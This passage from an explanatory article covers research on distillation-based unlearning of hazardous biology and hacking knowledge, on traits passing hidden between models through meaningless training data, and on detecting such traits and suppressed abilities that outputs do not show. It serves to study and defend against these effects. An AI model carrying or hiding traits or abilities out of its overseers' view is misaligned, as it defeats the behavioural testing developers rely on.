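Here N is random noise, β scales it, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. A larger α makes relearning slower but takes more computing. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% as much computing. On Gemma-2-2B it slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they had distilled on too little text.

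### What a developer can infer from the data

A developer can inspect training data for traits that are openly expressed and remove some of them. But the same list of numbers can give one model a preference for owls and leave another unchanged, so the developer also needs to know which model generated the data and whether that model and the student share a base. A company imitating a competitor's model usually starts from a different base, so its model probably won't pick up traits from meaningless patterns, but it can still pick up attitudes hinted at in ordinary answers. A company that trains new models on text from its own earlier ones may face both risks.

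The developer can learn more by examining the student. Amjith and colleagues worked out which words the changes in students' weights made more likely, and used those words to identify the trait of nearly every student without access to the training data. Testing behaviour is less reliable, since the preference for wolves almost vanished when the standard instruction was missing. A model can also retain an ability that its outputs don't show. The suppressed model's outputs gave little sign of Korean, and only further training on Korean revealed how much of the ability was left.
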